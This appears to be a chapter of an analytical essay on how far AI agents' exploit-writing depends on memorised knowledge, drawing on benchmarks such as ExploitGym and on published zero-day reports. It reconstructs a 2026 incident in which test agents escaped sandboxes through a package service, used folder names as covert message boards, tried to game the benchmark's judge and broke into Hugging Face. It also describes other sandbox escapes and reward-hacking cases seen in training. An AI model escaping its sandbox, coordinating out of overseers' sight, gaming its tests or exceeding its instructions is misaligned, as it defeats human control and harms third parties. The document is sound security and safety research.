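Every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench was public before the tests began, so memory of a published exploit could have contributed to any of the escapes. An agent that exploits an unpublished flaw can't be remembering a report of it, but it may remember the faulty program's source code, similar flaws elsewhere and the standard ways of turning a flaw into an attack. The CyberGym agents that found zero-days for Wang and colleagues may have had such memories too.

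How much this helps depends on how far the attack departs from what others have published. The table runs from copying to invention.

| Kind of attack | What others have published | What the agent has to add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a known exploit | The weakness and a working attack | A matching target | The login with Vagrant's default key |
| Adapting a known exploit | The weakness and an attack that does not quite fit | Changes for this target | Claude Opus 4.5's version of "shocker" |
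| Finding a variant of a known flaw | A similar mistake in the same or related code | The new flaw and a way to reach it | Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite |
| Attacking a new flaw with familiar techniques | General types of flaw and attack | The flaw and a plan of attack | Claude Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD |
| Inventing a technique | Background knowledge | The technique | No clear example yet |

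Some cases don't fit any one row exactly, such as an agent that is told about a published flaw but has to write its own exploit. It does more than adapt someone else's attack, but it didn't find the flaw.

### Variants of known flaws

Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of security researchers, describes the first real-world flaw found by the agent Big Sleep, which was in the database program SQLite. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, along with the programmers' notes, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. They chose this task because a past flaw gives a model a definite starting point, and because attackers kept finding variants of flaws that developers had patched.

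SQLite normally identifies a column by its position, but it uses −1 as a special value for a row's own identifier. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary position and wrote data just outside the memory set aside for it. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a vague suspicion about a different function. Its first test failed because its copy of SQLite lacked a component that the test needed. It searched the source code for a substitute and built a new test, which crashed the program. It explained the mistake clearly only after the crash.

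The substitute was a built-in SQLite feature. In other runs the model used this feature immediately, without searching, which the team took as a sign that it was using what it already knew. They wrote that the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did.

The model probably did not remember the flaw, or even the faulty code, because the flaw had not yet appeared in an official release. One of the project's test programs contained an older copy of the function without the flaw. A model that relied on its memory of the older version could have concluded that the function was safe.

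The code change the agent started from was only loosely related to the flaw, so calling the flaw a "variant" understates how new it was. The team could not find the flaw again with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing, the random-input testing that OSS-Fuzz does. They still thought a fuzzer built for a specific program would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Big Sleep later found another memory-corruption flaw in SQLite, affecting every version before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

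The Big Sleep account covers one successful run, but the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) also counted failures in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. He had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. In this type of flaw, a program releases a piece of memory and then continues to use it. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and told it to look for use-after-free flaws. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code or look anything up.

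In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw eight times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it three times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it. Heelan reports that o3 found nothing in 66 runs and raised 28 false alarms, or three to four for every correct report. (The o3 figures add up to 102, so one of them may be slightly wrong, or some runs may have counted twice.)

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the original flaw in only one of 100 runs. But another run reported a flaw he had not known about. When a user logged off, the kernel freed its record of that user from memory even if a second connection was still using the record. Heelan estimates about one useful report for every 50 useless ones.

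The new flaw and the one Heelan was using as a test both involve releasing the same record too early, and a reader commented that this resemblance made the discovery unsurprising. But by Heelan's account, the prompt named only the type of flaw, so o3 was not working from a description of the test flaw. The new flaw belongs somewhere between a variant and a new flaw of a familiar type.

In some of its reports on the original flaw, o3 also pointed out that the obvious repair, which Heelan had proposed, would not work if a second connection was open. Heelan had found the original flaw only recently, so o3 probably did not learn about the problem with the repair from a published discussion.

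Heelan compares the method to fuzzing, where most attempts can fail as long as the results can be checked. An agent with a command line can often check them by trying to exploit each suspected flaw.

### Claude Mythos Preview's zero-days

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They put each program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a security flaw. They started separate copies of the model on different files, taking the files most likely to contain flaws first, and had another copy check the resulting reports.

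| Program | Age of the flaw | What the flaw allows | How far the attack got |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 27 years | Crashing a machine over the network | The crash is the attack |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | 16 years | Writing a few bytes outside the intended memory | A crash, and further exploitation looks difficult |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Overwriting kernel memory over the network | Full control of the machine |
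| An unnamed virtual machine monitor | Not given | Writing to the host program's memory from inside a virtual machine | No working exploit |

The last of these, a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, is the most relevant to an agent's own environment because that program separates a virtual machine from its host. The model found the flaw but could not use it to take control of the host.

The FreeBSD attack combined familiar techniques with details the model had to discover, because they were specific to a flaw nobody had reported. The flaw was a buffer overflow, a familiar type in which a program copies more data than the destination can hold. The model took control with return-oriented programming, a well-known technique that rearranges pieces of code already in the target. But it also had to establish that the function lacked the usual defence against such overflows, and it found that another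 network service revealed information the attack needed. The attack was too long for the available space, so the model divided it into stages.

The FFmpeg flaw resembles the one in SQLite. FFmpeg used −1 to mark empty entries in a table, but an unusual video could produce a real entry with the same stored value. Training on many mistakes of this kind could lead a model to check how a program handles special values.

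Anthropic's team chose zero-days partly to rule out memory, arguing that if a model finds a flaw nobody knew about, it can't be because the flaw was in the training data. This is convincing for reports of the flaw, apart from the small chance that someone had described it somewhere obscure. But the model could easily have trained on the faulty code, since the OpenBSD flaw had been there for 27 years. In its conclusion, the team credits models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and describes the exploitation techniques as well understood but the flaws and combinations as new.

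The argument is weaker for flaws that were already public. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on these succeeded. They acknowledge that it might have drawn on earlier knowledge of the flaws, but they doubt it because its exploits for zero-days were just as sophisticated. This suggests that the model could have written the exploits without remembering published ones, but it might have remembered some anyway.

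In a footnote, they report that when they asked the model to exploit known kernel flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. If those runs also took place offline, it must have remembered the walkthroughs. They do not say whether it would have failed without that knowledge.

Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published the report, so outsiders could not examine most of the evidence. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its documents, which will let it prove later that the files already existed, but the fingerprints are not evidence of the documents' quality. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them.

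Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined the results of several cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It attributes some of the earlier doubts to tests of an older version of the model.

Other models have had similar successes on a smaller scale. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, to agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits for it under six combinations of defences, restrictions and goals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. The security company Forescout reports using AI tools to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, which manages login pages for wireless networks. Its researchers had missed one of the four in an earlier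 manual review.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, also tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts that had been attacked in the real world, where reports of the attacks appeared after every model's knowledge cutoff. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with up to eight attempts at each. The sample is small, but the model clearly did not need to remember a report of the attack to exploit these contracts.

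### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym, tests whether agents can turn a flaw into a working attack. It contains 898 real flaws, all since patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

The agent receives the vulnerable source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It has to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to obtain a secret string that is new each time. The agents could install standard software packages but not search the web, so they could not download a published exploit.

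Even if the agent obtains the secret, an AI judge reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the agent exploited a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. The main test allowed two hours and one attempt per flaw, with the usual defences switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Obtained the secret | Used the given flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
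|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Together the models exploited 190 of the 898 flaws they were given within two hours. The researchers do not have a working exploit for every flaw, so some of the rest may be impossible to exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 also often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons.

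These results come from special access programmes that switch off the developers' safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before its first tool call.

The best models solved about the same share of flaws in V8 as in ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe the V8 flaws as substantially harder. Mythos Preview succeeded on about 21% of each group, and GPT-5.5 on 14% of the flaws in ordinary programs and 15% of those in V8. The kernel was harder for Mythos Preview, which solved 12 of the 193 tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 22. The researchers explain that a change in the kernel's version or settings can alter its behaviour so much that each build needs its own strategy. A remembered exploit is therefore least likely to work unchanged on the kernel.

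Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was still finding new exploits after six hours. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre behind ExploitGym, reports that Mythos Preview's total rose from 127 at two hours to 204 at six. The ExploitGym paper gives 157 at two hours, so the newsletter may be using a different run. Either way, if the model had mainly been reproducing complete exploits from memory, most of its successes should have come early.

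Mythos Preview obtained 69 further secrets, and GPT-5.5 obtained 90, through attacks the judge did not accept. The researchers read some of these runs by hand. Most often, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the given one. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched for another by reading the code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing. The researchers take this as evidence that agents can discover flaws independently.

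Some of these attacks may instead have relied on memory. The targets are old versions of well-known programs, so they contain other flaws that have since become public, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may have prior knowledge of them. Someone would have to check each flaw against the public record and the model's training cutoff to separate remembered flaws from newly discovered ones.

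The judge seems fairly reliable, at least at identifying which flaw an agent used. The researchers compared two judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, each time accepting an attack that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Opus judge scored Mythos Preview. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, which hardly affects the result.

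But the experts checked only whether the attack used the given flaw, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judges detect a copied public exploit, especially one the agent remembered without mentioning its source. Most flaws in ExploitGym have no widely available exploit, according to the researchers, but those from Google's kernelCTF competition all do. Comparing the kernelCTF flaws with the other kernel flaws would be a useful test of memory, though an imperfect one, because the kernelCTF flaws are also known to be exploitable.

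When the researchers repeated only the successful tasks with defences such as randomised memory addresses switched on, the number of successes fell by 71% for Mythos Preview and 82% for GPT-5.5. The true effect of the defences is probably somewhat smaller, because an agent that succeeds once by luck may fail the next time even without them. To measure how much of the drop is due to luck, the researchers would also have to repeat those tasks with the defences off.

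The attacks that got past the defences are good evidence that remembered techniques matter. To escape V8's internal sandbox, for example, the agents used methods that the paper describes as known. It cites public accounts from 2016 to 2024 for several of the methods the agents used against V8 and the kernel. The agents could not search the web, so they had probably remembered at least some of these methods, though they may have worked out others themselves. In July 2026, agents also escaped their own sandbox while working on ExploitGym, according to the commentator kenhuangus.

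### A browser flaw from after the cutoff

One of GPT-5.4's successes involved a V8 flaw that Google's automated testing reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The agent started with a short description and a five-line input that crashed only a developer version of V8. The researchers describe each step but do not say where the knowledge for it came from, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

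| What the agent did | Main source |
|---|---|
| Tried the input on the ordinary version and got a harmless error | Observation |
| Worked out what confused V8 and changed the input so that V8 read memory it should not | Reasoning about the code |
| Checked that the extra data came from neighbouring memory | Observation |
| Tried to read the secret directly and failed | Observation |
| Arranged objects in memory and learned their addresses | Standard technique, plus observation |
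| Forged an object that let it read memory anywhere in the program | Standard technique, adapted to V8 |
| Located useful system functions and redirected V8 to run the program that reveals the secret | Standard technique, plus observation |

The second step was the least routine, because it turned an apparently harmless error into a security problem. The agent could not have remembered a report of this flaw, though it may have remembered how V8 represents objects. The later steps followed a common pattern in browser attacks, but the agent still had to find the right addresses and fit each technique to this version of V8.

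When the researchers switched the defences on, GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the attack. Randomised addresses and V8's sandboxes blocked the later steps, which used standard techniques. Knowing those techniques was not enough without a way around the defences. Mythos Preview found one for 17 of its 38 V8 exploits.

### Is this just memory at a higher level?

Combining known techniques is arguably still a form of memory, since the model has trained on thousands of flaws and attacks and applies the same patterns to new programs. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* similarly describes vulnerability research as matching known types of flaw and then searching for a way to reach and exploit them. Carlini and colleagues say that most human attackers don't invent techniques either.

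Nearly every attack described above uses a familiar type of flaw and familiar techniques, and a model that knew nothing about them would probably do much worse. But relying on this general knowledge is different from remembering a particular exploit. Removing one published exploit from Mythos Preview's training data would probably have made no difference to its FreeBSD attack, while removing everything about buffer overflows and return-oriented programming might have made a large one. Such a broad removal, however, would take away skill as well as memory.

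If "memory" includes everything a model learned in training, the objection applies to every trained model and isn't very informative. Anthropic's Firefox results count against the more useful claim that knowing the techniques is enough to explain the successes. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tried to exploit the same set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's outer defences. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The main techniques had been public for years, so both models had almost certainly trained on them. As with the container escapes, the newer model seems to have made much better use of the same material. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and says it did not train the model specifically for this work.

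An invented example shows why knowing the techniques still leaves a lot of work. Suppose an agent knows 20 techniques and an attack requires four different ones in a particular order. The number of possible sequences is

$$20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 = 116{,}280$$

If the agent learns only at the end whether the whole attack worked, it may have to try a large share of these. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs at most

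$$20 + 19 + 18 + 17 = 74$$

trials. In practice, reasoning rules out most of the options, and each technique also has many details to get right. But an agent that can observe the result of each step, as GPT-5.4 did with V8, has a much easier search than one that has the same knowledge and can't.

The closest example of an invented technique comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives agents 41 known V8 flaws with their patches and automatically scores each stage of the attack. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 21 of the flaws, and that no other model did so with any of them in the benchmark's common harness. In some runs, the model received extra prompts to keep it working or warn it that time was short. Cheng and colleagues say the harness added these prompts automatically, though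 The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes them as human hints.

For one flaw from 2023, the published exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the plan behind the model's exploit with someone who had written an earlier one, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says there was no public information about this technique. If so, the model did not learn the plan from a published account, although it probably assembled it from known components. The two experts had also thought of the plan independently, so the model's clearest advantage over them was that it carried the plan out.

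## What knowledge did agents use when they attacked their own test systems in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped from their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. Two detailed accounts appeared the following month: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The joint report's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

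About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity filters so that the tests would show the models' full abilities.

### From a package service to Hugging Face

The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet, so it was a possible way out of the sandbox. Many agents shared the same copy of it, so they could also use it to leave messages for each other.

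On 8 May, during training, an agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch files that the agent's own sandbox blocked. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had made Artifactory fetch material from the internet, partly by using tips from the board. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw that let them become administrators of Artifactory. Their heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and started a clean copy on 6 July, which erased the notes.

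The tests restarted on 7 July, and within a day the agents had internet access and a message board again. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines running their containers, and one of the agents got past OpenAI's network controls by attacking Artifactory. The next day, an agent found login tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such tokens and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to take over parts of its infrastructure.

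About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that no model had ever solved.

### Where the knowledge came from

The table sorts the main stages by source of knowledge. The last column is an interpretation, because neither report set out to measure memory.

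| Stage | Main source | What memory may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in Artifactory | Observation and reasoning | Familiar types of flaw, how Artifactory works |
| Building a message board | Observation | Habits learned in training |
| Predicting the test's secret strings | Published material, then a check on the real system | Perhaps the same published material |
| Choosing Hugging Face as a target | Background knowledge and web searches | What Hugging Face hosts |
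| Logging in to Hugging Face | Leaked credentials found online | Very little |
| Taking over Hugging Face's servers | Observation and reasoning | How common file formats and server software work |
| Taking over a host at OpenAI, 19 July | Observation of the kernel version, then a public exploit | How to adapt an exploit |
| Regaining control of Artifactory, 19 July | Keys and code that earlier agents had left | Very little |

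The new flaws in Artifactory are the best evidence that the agents didn't need to remember exploits, since none had been published for these flaws. Progress was also gradual. The first known attempt to reach the internet through Artifactory failed, the first success came 18 days later, and agents took another month to become administrators. But the flaws were familiar types. In one, Artifactory accepted a forged credential without properly checking its signature. In another, it processed untrusted data before checking that it was safe. A model trained on public security writing would have learned to look for mistakes like these.

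OpenAI reports that the two agents took control of their virtual machines but does not explain how, so it is unclear whether they used a published weakness. The omission is unfortunate because this stage is the most like SandboxEscapeBench.

Published information both helped and misled the agents when they attacked the test itself. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested how ExploitGym generates its secret strings, assuming that OpenAI had kept a default setting. The agents cited the benchmark's public paper in their messages. Another agent later obtained its own real secret string and confirmed the method. A published default had weakened a live system, as Vagrant's default key did in SandboxEscapeBench.

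The agents concluded from the same paper that ExploitGym's AI judge would reject any string obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the strings they had predicted. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the judge, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Their knowledge of the public benchmark was accurate, but it misled them about the version they were in. METR says the agents read the paper, which would mean they retrieved this knowledge, though a model with a late enough cutoff could also have trained on it.

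### A target without an exploit

The agents chose Hugging Face because they expected it to have something useful. As early as 13 May, an agent that could not find a file elsewhere reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main board identified a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so the agent asked whether any other agent had login credentials.

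The agents probably already knew that Hugging Face hosts datasets and benchmarks. This knowledge gave them a place to search and later to attack, but no method of attack. They found the specific dataset and the credentials online.

What the agents hoped to find is less clear. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR thinks most were more interested in how the scorer worked. It examined 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour and found that 97 showed signs of interest in the scorer and 89 showed signs of interest in solutions or records of other attempts. An AI system did the sorting, and METR had little time to check it. Some agents thought Hugging Face might be running the programs they were supposed to exploit, but the agents assigned to look for such a connection found none.

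Once they had accounts, the agents uploaded specially made datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files and, later, run the agents' commands. These attacks used ordinary features of data formats and server software. A model may know those features well from training, but the agents still had to discover that Hugging Face's servers handled them unsafely. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face's team noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits, and that the main difference was speed. That speed could have come from memory, from having several hundred agents work on the same problem, or from both.

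### The exploit they looked up

On 19 July, agents inside an Artifactory container at OpenAI checked their host machine's kernel version and identified a recent, publicly known flaw in it. They fetched a public exploit, adapted it to the machine and took control of the host. From there they moved into connected systems. This happened after the Hugging Face attack and played no part in it.

The agents downloaded the exploit, even though this is the kind of attack in which a remembered exploit should be most useful, because it involved a known flaw in a very widely used program. OpenAI does not say whether the agents remembered that this kernel version was vulnerable or looked that up too. The flaw's CVE number dates from 2026, so the model's training may well have ended before the flaw was made public. The agents had internet access, so they didn't need to remember the exploit, though they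 still needed the skill to adapt it.

In a separate test on the same day, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory mostly by reusing other agents' work. Earlier agents had left an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. The new agents used these to forge a valid credential. The key was almost certainly too new for any model to have memorised.

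The message board was also a shared store of knowledge outside the models' weights. Agents posted thousands of files there, including working attack code that other agents copied and improved. After one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a reproduction of it, hundreds of others could use the technique without having discovered or remembered it. More agents in this incident probably relied on retrieved knowledge than on any other kind, though a few had to discover the techniques first.

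### What a model can learn by training inside its environment

A model can also learn about its environment through reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. If an agent earns a high score by exploiting a weakness in its sandbox, the training encourages similar attempts, and details of the weakness may stay in the weights even if nobody has published them.

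OpenAI found examples of such rewards when it reviewed the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time.

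In one of the research model's training runs, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious, with more agents sharing data they should have kept private.

The research model had also trained during the period when agents could use the original message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. On 8 July, after OpenAI had erased that board, agents running on this model found a new way to make one, by putting messages in the names of folders. Earlier agents had written their notes in files, using a shared login that OpenAI had since withdrawn.

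OpenAI says the model had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that this probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious. It believes the habit began with an official tool for working with other agents, through which the model had learned that cooperation was useful. Such a habit is closer to skill than to memory of a particular program. But OpenAI also lists the use of Artifactory for internet access among the behaviours that developed during training, so the model may have remembered something about Artifactory in particular.

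METR and Redwood Research's account of the agent that founded the main board looks more like discovery than recall, although they did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agent began by exploring Artifactory, looking for leaked code or other information. It noticed that it could create folders and ran some tests. Seven hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible and seeing that other agents were using the same service, it wrote that folder names could carry messages. It did not know that other agents had started a different board several hours earlier. OpenAI's log fits this account, since it records the first new folder about seven hours before the time METR gives for the first message.

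An agent that remembered the May message board in any detail would probably have had the idea sooner. Training may still have influenced the steps that led to the idea, such as exploring Artifactory when stuck and expecting other agents to help. The agent's written reasoning might not show this influence, because a model can follow a habit without any record of how it learned the habit.

The speed of the board's return is also ambiguous evidence that the model had learned from the earlier episode. In the spring, about three weeks passed between the first file that agents are known to have written to Artifactory and the first message. In July, agents were exchanging messages within about 20 hours of the first runs in METR's data. But by then OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days, so one of them would probably have had the idea quickly even without learning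 it from the earlier episode. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, and those agents cannot have learned the idea from OpenAI's training runs.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same tasks to versions of the research model from before and after it trained in the affected environment, using a clean copy of Artifactory for some tasks and a different package service for others. If the later version misused both services more than the earlier one did, it had learned a general habit, whereas an increase only with Artifactory would mean it had learned something about that program. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators of such incidents to ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

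### Was Artifactory's code in the training data?

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that the agents found the flaws without prior knowledge of the package service's code. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, writes that the service is closed source and that its code was never in the agent's training set. GitLab does not name the service, but the details match Artifactory. If the claim is right, it greatly strengthens the case that the agents relied on skill rather than memory.

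GitLab could know that the flaws were new because JFrog and OpenAI had publicly confirmed it. But it is not in a position to know what was in OpenAI's training data, and it gives no evidence. It also competes with JFrog, so it is not a neutral judge of JFrog's product, though this claim does not obviously favour either company.

Willison points out that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 credit OpenAI staff with eight CVEs. This supports the claim that there were new flaws, but not the claim about training data. It also doesn't mean that the agents used all eight flaws in the attack, because OpenAI (2026) says its models found other Artifactory vulnerabilities during its review.

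Artifactory is also only partly closed source. JFrog has for many years offered an open-source edition with fewer features than its commercial editions, so some of the program's code may have been in the training data. That would matter most if the flaws were in code the editions share. Artifactory also relies on public components. One of the flaws that agents used in July was in the part that handles packages for the programming language Ruby, and that part runs on an open-source program called JRuby. A model would have learned more about how Artifactory behaves from manuals, forum posts and reports of older flaws.

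The agents may also have been able to study the program itself. From 29 June, they could run commands inside Artifactory with the service's own permissions, which would normally let them read at least some of its program files. Compiled files are harder to understand than source code, but a capable agent can often work out what they do. OpenAI does not report that any agent tried. This access cannot explain how the agents found the flaw of 26 June, because they used that flaw to get the access. The rebuild on 6 July removed the access. Anything the agents had learned about the program would have helped later agents only if it survived somewhere else, such as in the weights of a model trained on records of those runs.

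GitLab's article also makes the discovery sound more sudden than it was. It says the agents compromised the service within about the first half hour of the test, and it treats the flaw that made them administrators as part of the July escape. OpenAI's report, published two weeks later, dates that flaw to 26 June and says OpenAI had blocked it before the July tests began. By then, agents had been probing Artifactory for two months.

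Even if none of Artifactory's source code was in the training data, the research model may already have been familiar with the program, because it had trained in sandboxes that used Artifactory. A model can become familiar with a closed program by using it.

### Other incidents in 2026

In another case that year, the source of the exploit is uncertain. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could run in a Linux virtual machine on a user's Mac. Researchers at the company Accomplish AI showed that it could escape using a flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw gave the agent control of the virtual machine but not of the Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the rest of the escape depended on how Cowork was set up. The virtual machine should have contained the effects of the flaw, but the Mac's file system was available inside it, so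 anyone with full control of the virtual machine could change the user's files.

SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the flaw a zero-day but also says that Linux's developers fixed it in mid-June. The vulnerability was therefore already known when Accomplish AI disclosed its findings on 23 July.

According to TechRadar, the researchers say they connected a folder, sent the agent one short message and watched it escape. This leaves open where the exploit came from. It could have been in the folder or the message, or the agent could have looked it up, written it or remembered it from training. Memory is the least likely source, because few models in use in July would have trained on reports from June. The case shows that the agent could carry out the escape, but it isn't evidence that memory helped.

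General technical knowledge seems to have mattered more in an incident reported in November. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model whose proxy, the server that relays a sandbox's network traffic, had stopped working. The model wrote code to build network packets directly and probed services in Amazon's cloud while trying to reach the internet. The rules for building packets are public standards, so the model could easily have memorised them, but they apply to almost any network and don't describe a flaw in this one.

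IT Brief New Zealand describes a third case, in which a model developed a better method for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only in Slack, a messaging program. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which call for submissions through the code-hosting website GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox that let it upload its work. Earlier models had failed at this step and given up. As in the Hugging Face attack, the agent learned from public information where to go but had to find the way out of the sandbox itself. It seems to have succeeded through greater persistence and skill, since the earlier models had access to the same instructions.

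A model may also recognise the test it is taking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, while working on it. A model can do this from memory, if it was trained on descriptions of the benchmark or its questions, or by searching the web for the wording of a question. It can then look for published answers or scoring code to help it cheat, which resembles what the ExploitGym agents did with the ExploitGym paper. Recognising the test does not by itself give an agent a way out of its sandbox.

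### What the logs cannot show

A log can show that an agent downloaded an exploit or checked a kernel version, but recall usually leaves no separate trace. The agents' written reasoning is only partial evidence of it. An agent that names an old exploit, as Opus 4.5 did in SandboxEscapeBench, has clearly remembered something. But a model can also use knowledge without mentioning it, or present something it made up as a memory. Several agents expressed great excitement when they found the message board, which suggests that they had not expected to find one in that run, but this is little evidence of what the model had learned in training.

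The records of the July incident also have gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and most of the transcripts are missing small parts. If a missing part contained a web search, knowledge that an agent had looked up could appear to be remembered. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. METR found that the model made errors and often accepted the agents' own view of events. None of the investigation's seven questions was about where the agents' technical knowledge had come from.

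A more direct test would be to ask the research model about Artifactory, the benchmark and the kernel flaw without giving it tools or internet access. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to its weights. The test may still be possible because OpenAI put the saved versions in restricted storage. To interpret the answers, outsiders would also need to know which systems were part of the model's training, but OpenAI removed some details of that training from METR's report.

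## Would hiding or removing the knowledge protect the environment?

Developers who worry about what an agent knows can keep the design of the environment secret, remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or change the environment so that the knowledge is no longer useful. The table shows how each response affects the four sources of an attacker's information.

| Response | Memorised | Retrieved | Observed | Newly worked out |
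|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the design secret | Less for future models to learn | Less to look up | Little effect | Slows the work |
| Remove knowledge from the model | Main effect | None | None | Some effect, if skill goes too |
| Repair and isolate the system | Much of it stops working | Much of it stops working, and cutting the network blocks web searches | Fewer weaknesses to see | Fewer flaws to find and use |

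### Keeping the design secret

The case against relying on secrecy is older than computers. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, code books and machines. The key, a short piece of information that lets the correspondents read each other's messages, should still be secret. The third was that the correspondents could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

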